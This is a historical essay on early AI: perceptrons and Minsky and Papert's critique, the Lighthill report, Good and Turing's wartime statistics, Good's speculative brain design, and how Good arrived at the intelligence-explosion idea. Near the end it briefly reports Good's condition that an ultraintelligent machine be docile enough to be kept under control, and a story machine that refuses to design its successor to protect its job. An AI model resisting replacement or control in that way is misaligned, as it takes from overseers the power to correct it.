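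The proposal shares two ideas with Turing. Its goal is to make a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human being, a behavioural standard like Turing's, and it relies on the general-purpose computer, which he had conceived. Shannon knew Turing's views at first hand because the two had discussed thinking machines in New York during the war. But the proposal does not include the imitation game or the child machine. In discussing networks, it mentions Uttley but not Turing, whose 1948 report was still unpublished. That report described intellectual activity as mainly search. According to Copeland and Proudfoot, Newell and Simon reached the same idea independently eight years later.

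The first artificial intelligence programs ran in Britain in 1951 and 1952. Copeland and Proudfoot therefore call it a myth that the field began at Dartmouth, as many accounts say, and would sooner choose Bletchley Park as its birthplace. But the Dartmouth group gave the field its name, and four of its members later led the main American laboratories. Michie estimated that by the early 1970s the American effort was at least twenty times the size of the British one.

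### The perceptron

Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley ran the first computer simulations of neural networks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1954. Their networks had at most 128 neurons, with connections of adjustable strength, and learned to recognise simple patterns. Clark and Farley could destroy up to a tenth of the neurons in a trained network without affecting its performance.

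Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, took this much further with the perceptron. Rosenblatt (1958) described it in his laboratory's magazine as a machine that would perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". It has a grid of light-sensitive points, which feed "association units" through random connections. In the simplest version, these units form two sets, one favouring response 1 and the other response 0. Each unit has a "value", which measures how strongly it signals when active. The machine gives the response whose active units have the larger total value.

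The learning rule increases the value of active units, and does so faster for those on the side of the chosen response. During training the experimenter can force the correct response. In the following example, units a, b and c favour response 1, and units d, e and f favour response 0. A square activates a, b, d and e, and a circle activates b, c, e and f. Each active unit gains 2 if it is on the side of the chosen response and 1 if it is on the other side.

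| Step | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square shown, response 1 forced | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Circle shown, response 0 forced | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Before training, each shape gives a tie between responses 0 and 1. After training, the square gives 3 + 4 = 7 for response 1 and 2 + 4 = 6 for response 0, so the machine answers 1. The circle gives 6 for response 1 and 7 for response 0, so the machine answers 0.

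Rosenblatt calculated that a perceptron with 100 units in each set, after seeing 100 squares and 100 circles, would correctly classify shapes from its training 92 per cent of the time and new ones 85 per cent of the time. He also admitted that this version did not live up to his opening promise, because without an experimenter to force responses, it ended up giving the same answer to everything.

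Good was unimpressed by Rosenblatt's work on the perceptron. He had heard that Rosenblatt told a symposium the month before that his earlier mathematics was superseded and his new mathematics was incorrect. Good also thought nobody had properly reported the experiments. There was a rumour that a perceptron could tell squares from circles. Good's explanation was that, after enough examples, any new square would cover much the same area as an earlier one, and he did not think this amounted to having the concept of a square. He listed Rosenblatt's main contributions as a good name with plenty of publicity and a $100,000 grant, a lot of thinking about inhibition, and some attempted theorems that might attract mathematicians.

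He still thought the theorems were worth pursuing. He also defended the random wiring, arguing that a large enough random network will contain every smaller network anyone might need, whereas a planned network may leave out the right one. Good later developed his own theory about groups of neurons.

Rosenblatt went on to use a better rule, which changes the weights only after a mistake:

new weight = old weight + (correct answer − actual answer) × input

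If the machine outputs 0 when it should output 1, the rule adds 1 to the weight of every active input. If it outputs 1 when it should output 0, the rule subtracts 1 from each of those weights. Rosenblatt and others proved that if some set of weights sorts all the examples correctly, this rule will find such a set after a finite number of corrections.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert studied tasks for which no such weights exist. Take two points, x and y, each with its own association unit. The machine should answer 1 if exactly one of them is dark, which is the "exclusive or" that Turing's B-type networks cannot compute. Let the weights be v and w, and let the machine answer 1 when the total exceeds a threshold t. Then:

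- x alone must give 1, so v > t
- y alone must give 1, so w > t
- neither must give 0, so t is at least 0
- both together must give 0, so v + w is at most t

The first two lines imply that v + w is greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so v + w is also greater than t. This contradicts the last line, so no weights can satisfy all the lines.

An association unit connected to both points would solve this small case. But Minsky and Papert proved that telling whether a picture has an odd number of dark points takes at least one unit connected to every point. They also proved that no perceptron whose units each cover a limited number of points can tell, for pictures of every size, whether a figure is in one piece. Training the connections into the association units, or adding more layers, might have helped, but nobody had a good method for it. Minsky and Papert guessed, wrongly,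 that the extension would be "sterile". In the following years, most of the field worked on programs.

### The Lighthill report

Michie became director of Edinburgh University's Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception in 1966. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, describes the quarrels there over administration and access to computers. Edinburgh also wanted money for an expensive American machine. The Science Research Council, the main public funder, doubted that the field was delivering what it had promised. It asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who worked outside the field, to survey it. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the Council steered this apparently independent survey from the start. He traces Lighthill's criticisms to a lifelong belief that the best research stays close to practical problems.

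Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), in the *Lighthill Report*, published the survey with four replies. Lighthill had spent two months on it, and Good is on his list of about fifty people whose writings or advice he had used. He sorted the field into three categories:

- A, advanced automation: machines that replace people at particular tasks, such as reading print or working out chemical structures.
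- B, building robots: machines that imitate human abilities without doing a useful job, including programs that play chess. He also called this the bridge, because its main justification was what it could give to the other two.
- C, computer-based study of the central nervous system, in people and animals.

Lighthill found respectable if disappointing progress in automation and in the study of the nervous system, but thought the work meant to link the two had failed. He blamed this mainly on the combinatorial explosion. Programs succeeded only when programmers had built in a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject, so he thought most of the intelligence was human. The best chess programs played like county club players, and he credited this mainly to the people who had devised their scoring rules. He wrote that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever". He praised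 one exception, Terry Winograd's program that conversed in English about toy blocks, but expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent anyone from extending it to a wider world.

Michie replied that robots are test equipment. He compared them to wind tunnels, which are used to test ideas in aerodynamics, the theory that links aircraft design to the study of birds. He thought a theory of intelligence, still at a primitive stage, joined the two sides of the field in the same way. He complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading Americans, and suggested that Lighthill should have asked to see the robot work when he visited Edinburgh. According to Agar, Lighthill's picture of the field probably came from Michie himself, who had drawn it in the mid-1960s as two masses joined by a bridge with a question mark on it.

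Michie's colleague Christopher Longuet-Higgins took Lighthill's side. He valued AI for what it could explain about human thought and coined the term "cognitive science" in his reply.

McCarthy made the most searching criticism in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He argued that Lighthill's three categories left out the field's main scientific work, which was to study problems and the information needed to solve them, regardless of who or what solves them. He thought, for example, that a chess player has to look ahead whether it is a brain or a computer. He also said that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had used heuristics to reduce it. Lighthill had cited automatic aircraft landing as a success for ordinary engineering. McCarthy replied that this worked with radio signals and a clear runway, but that landing on a dirt strip with cows on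 it would take AI.

McCarthy wrote that "Lighthill had his shot at AI and missed", but he also criticised the field. He thought that too many papers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how, and that inventors of general schemes had promised too much. He rated the field's success as only moderate. The evidence from 1973 suggests that he shared much of Lighthill's disappointment, but they disagreed about whether general research was worth funding.

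In Britain Lighthill's view prevailed. Funding for basic research dried up quickly, according to Bushell, and the loss of confidence lasted almost a decade, although some work continued. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex in 1974. Lighthill, who was not a neutral witness, claimed in 1982 that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, with Michie on the sidelines.

### The return of networks

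By Muggleton's account, programming remained the main approach until the mid-1980s. By then researchers had a practical way to train a network's inner layers, by working backwards from the errors in its output. A group in San Diego trained a network to form the past tenses of English verbs, and it correctly produced irregular forms such as "wept" and "clung" for verbs it had not been trained on.

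The generative AI tools whose "explosion" Bushell mentions in 2025 are trained networks, as are the language models that passed Turing's test in Jones and Bergen's 2026 study. They are a success for the idea of imitating the brain, but only in a loose sense. Good had listed fifteen features of the brain and asked how many a designer should copy. Today's networks have vast numbers of units and connections, work in parallel, use the same units for many purposes and start from random values, but they do without all-or-none firing and the cortex's seven or more types of neuron.

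Good guessed that efficient machines would combine a general-purpose computer, for the parts of thinking that people had completely analysed, with partly random networks for the rest. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026 fits that description well, because Claude, a trained network, helped to find the argument and Lean checked it using fully analysed rules of logic.

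## Good's design for an intelligent machine

People remember *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) for one early paragraph on the intelligence explosion, but about thirty of its roughly fifty pages cover how a brain recalls what it knows and how a machine might do the same. Good thought that recalling something means weighing clues, which he had learnt to do from Turing in Hut 8. Muggleton sees strong parallels between codebreaking, which works back from messages to the settings of a machine, and machine learning, which works back from observations to a model that fits them.

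### Weight of evidence

The weight of evidence that an observation E gives to a hypothesis H is

log [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

where P(E | H) is the probability of E if H is true and P(E | not H) is its probability if H is false. Turing called the ratio the "factor", because it is the number by which E multiplies the odds on H. With logarithms, one can add up separate pieces of evidence instead of multiplying them. If the logarithms are to base 10, the unit is the ban, which stands for a factor of 10. A deciban is a tenth of a ban, or a factor of about 1.26. In *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979), Good called a deciban or half-deciban about the smallest change in evidence that human intuition can perceive.

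Suppose a codebreaker suspects that a message is a weather report and notices five things about it.

| Clue | Chance in a weather report | Chance in another message | Factor | Decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent before dawn | 60% | 30% | 2 | 3.0 |
| Unusually short | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Sent from far out at sea | 40% | 20% | 2 | 3.0 |
| Same length as yesterday's report | 30% | 15% | 2 | 3.0 |
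| No reply from the shore | 25% | 10% | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| All five | | | 50 | 17.0 |

Each of these clues is weak evidence alone, but together they turn even odds into 50 to 1. Adding them is valid only if the clues are independent, both among weather reports and among other messages.

The starting odds matter too. Turing explained this to newcomers in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a wartime paper that stayed secret until 2012. His example is a man who may have died of heart failure. The man died in bed, his father died of heart failure, and his bedroom was on the ground floor. Together these facts give 18.1 decibans of evidence for heart failure, based on figures that Turing called "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate". If one man in five dies of heart failure, the odds start at 1 to 4, or −6 decibans, so the total is 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1.

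Hut 8 usually had weaker clues than these. Turing's method for the naval Enigma, called Banburismus, could cut the possible wheel orders from 336 to 42, few enough for the Bombes to test. It depended on finding stretches of two messages that the Germans had enciphered at the same machine settings. According to Zabell, if a codebreaker wrote two such stretches one above the other, the letters matched in about one place in 17, compared with one in 26 for random letters. A match therefore adds 10 × log(26/17), or 1.8 decibans, to the evidence that the settings were the same, and a mismatch subtracts 0.09. The longest Enigma messages had 200 letters, so even a correctly aligned pair would produce only about 4 decibans on average. Turing got more evidence from them by also scoring runs of matching letters, which are much more common in real language than in random text.

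The staff did this work on sheets printed in the town of Banbury, which gave the ban its name. Good soon suggested scoring in whole numbers of half-decibans, which made most scores single digits and saved about half the time. He could not mention Banbury in his 1950 book, so he wrote only that Turing had suggested borrowing the notation of bels and decibels from acoustics.

### Estimating what has never happened

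German naval operators chose three-letter groups from a book that listed all 17,576 of them, and they had favourites. Turing used these habits to find out which of nine enciphering tables was in force on a given day. He needed the probability that an operator would choose each group, but most groups had turned up rarely or never. The obvious estimate is the group's share of past choices, which gives an unseen group a probability of zero, so a single new group would rule out the correct table.

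Turing's solution was to count how many kinds of thing had occurred once, how many twice, and so on. Let N be the number of observations and N<sub>r</sub> the number of kinds seen exactly r times. He estimated the probability of any one kind seen r times as

(r + 1) × N<sub>r+1</sub> / (N × N<sub>r</sub>)

For a kind never seen, r is 0 and the estimate is N<sub>1</sub> / (N × N<sub>0</sub>). There are N<sub>0</sub> such kinds, so the unknown N<sub>0</sub> cancels out and their total probability is N<sub>1</sub>/N. In *The population frequencies of species* (1953), Good credited Turing with the general formula. Good told Banks that he himself had deduced the simple formula for the chance that the next word will be new. Statisticians call the method Good–Turing estimation.

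Suppose a birdwatcher sees 20 birds: seven sparrows, four starlings, three robins, two wrens, and one each of jay, heron, owl and kingfisher. Four species appeared once, so the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 4/20, or 20 per cent. This is reasonable because, if we set each bird aside in turn, four of the 20 belong to a species that is not among the other 19.

The formula also lowers the estimate for each species seen once, from 5 per cent to 2 × 1/(20 × 4), or 2.5 per cent. But it gives starlings a probability of zero, because no species appeared five times. In practice one has to smooth such gaps in the counts first, and Good's 1953 paper discusses how.

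Geneticists now use estimates of this kind to decide how many more genomes to sequence, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) describes. The method also helps explain why language models make things up. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) considers facts that a model cannot work out from anything else, such as a stranger's birthday. If the model's probabilities are accurate overall, it will invent such facts at a rate close to the share of them that occur only once in its training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) extends the estimate to allow for answers such as "I don't know".

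Good thought that an intelligent machine would need probabilities for events that had never occurred, since people sometimes define intelligence as the ability to adapt to new circumstances. Good–Turing estimation gives only the total probability of all unseen events, so the machine also has to judge which of them are more likely than others.

Good's example was the association between words. A vocabulary of 30,000 words contains about 450 million pairs, too many for anyone to measure every association by counting how often the words occur together. But someone who has never seen "ferry" and "fare" together can tell that they are connected, because a ferry is like a bus and bus passengers pay fares. Good therefore wanted machines to group similar words into "clumps", and he named the study of clumps botryology. Language models have largely solved this problem without a separate theory of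 clumps. As they learn to predict text, they come to represent words with similar uses in similar ways.

### Recall as a library search

Good treated recall as a special case of finding a document in a library. A reader supplies some index terms, W<sub>1</sub> to W<sub>m</sub>, and the system works out how likely each document D is to be the right one. If the terms are independent, the rule is

log P(D | W<sub>1</sub>, …, W<sub>m</sub>) = log P(D) + I(D, W<sub>1</sub>) + … + I(D, W<sub>m</sub>)

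where I(D, W) is the logarithm of the factor by which the term W multiplies the probability of D. With only two documents to choose between, this is the same as adding decibans. The search might stop after ten documents, or once those it has found account for 95 per cent of the probability.

A person trying to remember a name uses clues in place of index terms. Good was almost certain that the brain compares the clues with many memories at once, because nerve signals are too slow to check them one by one. He also based an argument on how often people use different words. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot had explained these frequencies by assuming that the effort of finding the r-th most common word is roughly proportional to log r. The 1,000th word would then take three times as much effort as the 10th, whereas searching a list one word at a time would take a hundred times as much.

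This account explains why people are often sure of a name they had great trouble recalling, since the name brings back further clues once they find it. A wrong name brings back wrong clues, which can block the right name for several seconds.

The weak point is the assumption that clues are independent. Two clues can be worth more together than the sum of their separate values, as two bishops are in chess. Good added correction terms for pairs of clues, then for threes, and so on. The simplest perceptrons have no such terms, so they cannot compute "exclusive or". But Good saw that nobody could estimate all the correction terms directly, since 30,000 words form about 4.5 trillion groups of three.

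Developers of language models let training adjust all the model's numbers together, rather than writing down a probability for each memory or a correction for each group of clues, as Good proposed. Some of the arithmetic is still similar. A language model gives every candidate for the next word a score, and the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds between those words. The software that fetches documents for a model to read is closer to Good's library, but it supplements the model's own memory.

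### Assemblies and subassemblies

Good thought the brain might deal with combinations of clues through overlapping groups of neurons. He started from the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 theory that a single element of thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that keep one another active for about half a second. Each neuron belongs to many assemblies, so losing one neuron does little harm. Good told Banks that Hebb's book and the perceptron had provoked him to write the 1965 paper.

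Good estimated the size of an assembly by analogy with a punched-card system in which each index term has its own random set of holes and a card carries the holes for all its terms. The cards can differ most when half of the positions have holes. Good assumed 20 terms to a card, because twenty questions is a reasonably fair game. If each term uses a fraction a of the positions, then (1 − a)<sup>20</sup> should equal ½, so a is about 1/30. An assembly would then occupy a thirtieth of the cortex, or about 170 million neurons. Good admitted that this was not much better than a guess.

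Nothing in Hebb's original theory stopped an assembly from spreading until it filled the whole cortex. His student Peter Milner added inhibition between nearby neurons. Good preferred a central control that damps the rest of the cortex more strongly as activity rises.

Good's main addition was the subassembly, a smaller and more tightly connected group inside an assembly. When an assembly tires and breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds. Two thoughts are associated if their assemblies share subassemblies, so the subassemblies still active help determine which thought comes next.

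Good applied this to people who can recite hundreds of digits of pi. Suppose such a person has one assembly for each digit from 0 to 9. The last digit alone cannot determine the next, because 6 is sometimes followed by 5 and sometimes by 2. But if no run of six digits occurs twice in the part they have memorised, the last six are enough, and 415926 is always followed by 5. Subassemblies that fade at different rates could record how recently each digit was active, and so determine the next digit.

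Overlaps between assemblies could also record combinations, but only small ones. Two unrelated assemblies would share about 1/900 of the cortex. Six would share about seven neurons, and seven would share less than one on average. Good did not think this limit mattered much, since statisticians usually ignore interactions between so many things.

Good offered this as speculation and reported no experiments of his own. Today's networks spread each concept over many units and use each unit for many concepts, as he expected. Language models also choose the next word based on recent ones, but they can refer back directly to thousands of words of text instead of depending on traces that fade within seconds. Nothing in their design corresponds to a subassembly.

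### Meaning as economy

People often remember the meaning of a text for a long time, but seldom its exact wording. Good explained this with an idea from communications engineering called regeneration, in which equipment along a line replaces each distorted pulse with a clean one. A listener similarly replaces a stretch of sound with a word, and a string of words with a meaning, which leaves less to store and process at each step. When a sound is unclear, the listener can keep several candidates with their probabilities and use context to choose among them.

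To estimate the saving, Good supposed that there are 100 ways to word each proposition. A brain that stored meanings would then need a hundredth of the space of one that stored every wording. The saving on associations is much greater. Linking "the ferry is late" to "we shall miss the train" in every wording of both would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, links, but one link between the two meanings is enough. The figure of 100 was a pure guess, but whatever the true number is, the saving on associations is its square.

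Good also used weight of evidence to describe what a statement means to a particular listener. For every thought A that might come next, he took

log [P(A | told that S is true) / P(A | told that S is false)]

and suggested the whole set of these values as a first approximation to the meaning of S. Its denial then has the same values with the signs reversed. He decided against comparing being told S with being told nothing, because the result would depend on how far the listener already believed S, and belief should have little to do with meaning.

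Good thought people could build the machine without first solving the problem of meaning. He expected a neural network to learn meaning through reward and punishment, much as a child does. He suspected that another approach, inventing a language with a single standard form for every statement, might itself take an ultraintelligent machine. He also insisted that the machine must be fluent in ordinary language, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor.

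Language models have confirmed the most important part of Good's design. They translate, paraphrase and explain although nobody programmed a theory of meaning into them, and sentences that mean much the same produce similar patterns of numbers inside them. This economy of representation is imperfect, because rewording a question can still change a model's answer. Reward and punishment play a smaller part than Good expected, since models learn most of their language by predicting text.

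Good was wrong about the order in which machines would gain abilities. He thought a baby's first grasp of objects and sounds was more remarkable than anything it learns later, so he expected most of the difficulty to lie in building a machine as intelligent as an ape. He wanted the machine to have senses, and perhaps artificial limbs, to make it easier to teach. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis without having a body or first going through a stage of ape-like intelligence.

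### Radios, synapses and a computer

Good expected electronic parts to pulse about a million times faster than neurons. But the cortex has some five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections, and they work in parallel. He therefore thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units operating at the same time. He added that this might not be necessary if the machine's parts were more reliable than neurons.

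Connecting so many artificial neurons would take an enormous amount of wiring, so Good suggested giving many of them a tiny short-range radio transmitter and receiver instead. Two neurons would be connected if they used the same or nearly the same frequency. More accurate tuning would strengthen the connection, so the machine would learn by improving its tuning.

Good was right about parallel working. Developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, each with many arithmetic units. The radios proved unnecessary because engineers simulate the network, as Turing had planned to do, instead of building a separate device for each neuron. Each connection is a number in memory and needs no wire. Good thought a machine could hardly keep 450 million word associations ready for immediate use unless it was ultraparallel. LLaMA-3.1-405B stores 900 times as many numbers.

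Good's rule for learning gives each artificial synapse, or connection, a small set of possible strengths. When a synapse helps to activate or inhibit a neuron, its strength has a small chance of rising one step. When it goes unused for a time, its strength has a small chance of falling. If a million synapses are in use and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing, about a thousand change. Good thought that without chance, the strengths would change too quickly for the machine to be useful. The decreases keep the synapses from all reaching full strength, and they also explain why people gradually forget what they do not recall.

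Modern training instead calculates how each connection affected the error in the output, then adjusts almost all of them slightly to reduce the error. Good never explained how a reward for a good answer would reach the synapses that had produced it, and this was the problem that held back networks with several layers. Developers now often round a finished model's numbers to a few levels, but to save memory rather than as a way of learning.

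Good also wanted to attach a large conventional computer to the network for the more formal operations, along with a big but slower information-retrieval system. He thought these would add little to the total cost. This part of the design is now ordinary practice, since language models run programs and search for documents while they work. It also resembles the division of labour Good had suggested in his IBM lecture.

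These resemblances do not show that Good influenced the people who built today's systems. He drew on Hebb, Rosenblatt, and McCulloch and Pitts, whose work was available to others in the field, so they could have reached similar ideas without reading him. The influence of his statistics is easier to trace, since both *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cite his 1953 paper for the estimate that he and Turing developed from their work on the naval Enigma.

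## How Good arrived at the intelligence explosion

Good's famous paragraph of 1965 was his fourth published passage on the subject in fourteen years. He cited the other three in support of it: a book review from 1951, his IBM lecture of December 1958 and his 1962 essay on the social implications of artificial intelligence. He built the argument up gradually, from three claims that later writers often treat as one:

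- Machines will exceed people in intellect.
- Machines will design better machines.
- The improvement will be fast.

Some of these claims could be true without the others. People might slowly build machines cleverer than themselves with no help from earlier machines. Machines might also improve machines without causing an explosion. Suppose a machine that scores 100 on some test of ability designs one that scores 110, which designs one that scores 115, and each later gain is half the one before. Each machine is better than the last, but none reaches 120. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) therefore uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for any process in which AI helps to improve AI, including cases where the gains soon shrink to almost nothing.

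### A machine that does its own programming

In 1951 Good reviewed a short book on calculating machines by the mathematician Douglas Hartree, who had kept an open mind about whether machines would ever "think for themselves". Good replied that if future machines could do so, machines designed before 1948 presumably could too, though less conveniently, because the task was to find a suitable program. The program would need an element of chance, which random numbers in the machine's store could supply. He thought such a machine might become "a modern oracle", and that it would probably go from being a person's intellectual inferior to their superior once it could do its own programming.

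The review is about the point at which machines overtake people. Good did not add that a self-programming machine would go on to produce a better programmer, or that anything would happen quickly, so when he cited the review later, he credited it with more than he had written. Turing had already written in 1950 that a machine might help to make up its own programs and predict the effects of changes to its own structure. Good's contribution was to make self-programming the threshold for overtaking people.

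It now looks too low. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists writing code for new AI systems among the jobs AI already helps with, though AI does not yet surpass people at everything. One reason is that a language model's abilities lie mostly in the numbers set by its training, which it cannot improve just by rewriting a program.

### Automata that build automata

Among the other writers of the period, von Neumann came closest to the idea of an intelligence explosion. At the Hixon Symposium in California in September 1948, he described a conflict between two seemingly obvious observations. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, so one expects each generation of machines to be simpler than the last. But living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and their descendants have become more complicated through evolution.

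To show that machines could do the same, he extended Turing's universal machine from calculating to building:

1. Machine A builds whatever a coded description specifies, using loose parts from its surroundings.
2. Machine B copies any description.
3. A controller, C, has A build a new machine and B copy the description. It then puts the copy inside the new machine and releases it.

If A, B and C are given a description of themselves, they build a complete replica that can also replicate itself. Changing the description produces a different machine, much as a mutation produces a different organism.

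In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, von Neumann added that there is a "critical size" for such machines, which he guessed was in the millions of parts. Machines below that size can build only simpler machines, but above it construction can "become explosive", with each automaton producing others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". By complexity he meant the difficulty of what a machine can do, and he considered the number of parts only the crudest measure of it.

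Von Neumann described machines producing more capable machines, generation after generation, and he even used the word "explosive". But he did not suggest that machines better at designing machines would design successors that were better at it still. His machine follows a description without having to understand it, and its descendants improve because the description changes. He also did not argue that the machines would overtake people or that the process would be fast. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a 2012 timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, reasonably calls von Neumann's lectures a precursor and dates the idea of an intelligence explosion to Good's IBM lecture.

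McCulloch (1952), in *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, went slightly further. He pointed out that von Neumann's machine could learn, which would let it make other machines "better adapted to its environment". The parent's experience would then improve its offspring. But a machine can be better adapted without being a better designer, and McCulloch was more interested in the past than the future. He suggested that humans were the product of a long line of robots "begotten of simpler robots, back to the primordial slime".

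Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, told listeners to the BBC programme *The '51 Society* that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". His reasons were that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. His forecast relied on machines learning and conversing, not on their designing better machines.

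### The 1958 lecture and the critical size

Good took the missing step at the very end of his IBM lecture. He said that once a machine is good enough, people can put it to work "designing an even better machine", and an "explosion" will clearly occur. The first machine might cost $100 million, he said, but it would help design a better one, which could then take over the design work. Machines would deal with all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work.

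Good had a second reason for expecting a sudden change, which does not depend on machines designing machines. He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was "somewhere near to the critical size", so he expected only a very short time between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones.

The phrase "critical size" comes from nuclear physics. In an atomic pile, each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, some of which escape before splitting another. If each neutron leads on average to 0.9 more, 100 neutrons dwindle to fewer than one after fifty rounds, but if the average is 1.1, they grow to nearly 12,000. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so whether the reaction dies out or grows depends on the pile's size.

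Turing had applied the comparison to minds in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He wrote that an idea put into most minds produces less than one idea in reply, but in a few it produces a whole theory, and he asked whether a machine could be made "super-critical" in this way. *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (Shannon, 1958) described von Neumann's critical size some months before Good spoke. Turing is the likelier source, since Good certainly knew his paper, and Good's lecture cites von Neumann only on making reliable machines from unreliable parts. But scientists in 1958 generally knew about atomic piles, so Good may have thought of the comparison himself.

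Von Neumann, Turing and Good also meant different things by critical size. For von Neumann it was the point where machines can build their equals, while Turing's comparison was about how ideas multiply. Good never defined the term, but he seems to have had the number of artificial neurons in mind. In a note to his 1962 essay, he passed on R. A. Fairthorne's warning that experiments with artificial neural networks may be very misleading if the networks have too few components.

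Because the transition might be short, Good said that simulating intelligence on general-purpose computers was "especially important". It would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He did not explain how, but he had just mentioned that such simulations had already achieved limited success. People could therefore get used to partly intelligent programs before anyone could build a complete mechanical brain.

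Good was right in that developers simulate today's neural networks on computers, and people have had several years to get used to language models that fall short of ultraintelligence. But he also believed that a mechanical brain would be of little use until it was near the critical size. Language models are already useful, which counts against that belief unless they are near that size.

### From a lizard to Newton

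In the lecture, Good had assumed a machine that was good enough. In the 1962 essay, he described how people might get one. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, he wrote, but its ancestors were human for only about a million of them. If evolution took three billion years, that is one part in 3,000. Good concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, "totally unable to ...".

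The rest would be a matter of money:

1. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times as much as the lizard.
2. "A further small percentage increase in cost" would reach the level of the baby Newton and better.
3. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine".

If a machine with a baby's intelligence cost £100 million, one with Newton's might cost £105 million. On this view there is no reason for machines to stop at the ordinary human level, because the gap between an average person and a genius is small compared with the gap between a lizard and a baby. Good had also noticed that a clever machine must be taught how it is built before it can improve its own design.

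In the 1962 essay, Good described an explosive development of science, which he defined as far faster than any science had developed before. He expected medicine and information retrieval to "make giant strides every month". Machines would have an advantage over human committees, whose members have to communicate by speech. The machines could exchange information so closely that whether they were one machine or several would be a matter of definition. If a selfish machine refused to design its replacement, people could let it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

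Good was also more doubtful here than in either of his other two statements of the explosion. He thought machines might have a ceiling and be "merely fantastically useful" for searching, translating and writing uninspired music and poetry. A brain with too many neurons might become unmanageable, as businesses and countries can. In that case he looked to specially bred human geniuses to bring about the explosion, and thought they might even find a way to raise the ceiling for machines. He still considered it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. One of the collection's editors added a note that some problems might hold up even a very good machine for a long time, and gave psychical research as the example.

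### The paragraph of 1965

Good gave talks on ultraintelligent machines in October 1962 and January 1963, and finished a first draft of his long paper that April. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument then takes only a few lines:

1. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
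2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
3. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good only implied that the process would repeat, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes. The first ultraintelligent machine would be a better designer than the people who designed it, so it should be able to design something better than itself. Its successor would then be a better designer still.

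Good's 1965 definition is stricter than his argument requires. A machine that was better than people at designing machines could start the process even if it was bad at poetry, and in 1958 Good had required only a machine that was "good enough". Readers who take the 1965 definition as the starting point may therefore expect the explosion to begin later than his reasoning implies.

He went on to call the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many later writers leave out this condition. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) and *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) both put a full stop after "make", while *Scientists in silico?* (2017) marks the cut with dots. Without the condition, Good seems to promise that human invention can safely stop. But he also left it out when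 he repeated the remark in his paper's conclusions.

*Scientists in silico?* counters Good with a remark by B. V. Bowden, the editor of *Faster Than Thought*, and calls it perhaps the best argument that nobody will ever build an ultraintelligent machine. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there is no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good had already answered this in 1965. He agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money. But he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence for double the cost, and no number of ordinary human brains would be a substitute for that. This repeats his lizard argument, but with a more cautious estimate of the extra cost than the "small percentage" of 1962.

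Good also returned to the machine from a science fiction story that refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. He wrote that such a machine could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. Turing had used the same phrase in 1947 for a computer that changes its own instructions.

### Who claimed what

The table sets the texts against the three claims.

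| Text | Machines will exceed people | Machines will design better machines | The improvement will be fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, 1948–49 | Not claimed | They can build better ones, but without designing them | Not claimed |
| Good, 1951 review | Probably, once a machine can program itself | Not claimed | Not claimed |
| Turing, 1951 | Yes | Not claimed | Yes, through learning and conversation |
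| McCulloch, 1952 | Not claimed | They could build better adapted ones | Not claimed |
| Good, 1958 lecture | Implied, since people no longer need to work | Yes | Yes, with a very short transition |
| Good, 1962 | Yes, at the level of Newton and better | Yes | Yes, faster than any science before |
| Good, 1965 | Yes, by definition | Yes | Yes, but only in the word "explosion" |

Good wrote less about speed in his widely quoted 1965 paragraph than in his earlier accounts. He gave no rate of improvement, and he left out both the short transition he had described in 1958 and the monthly strides he had described in 1962.

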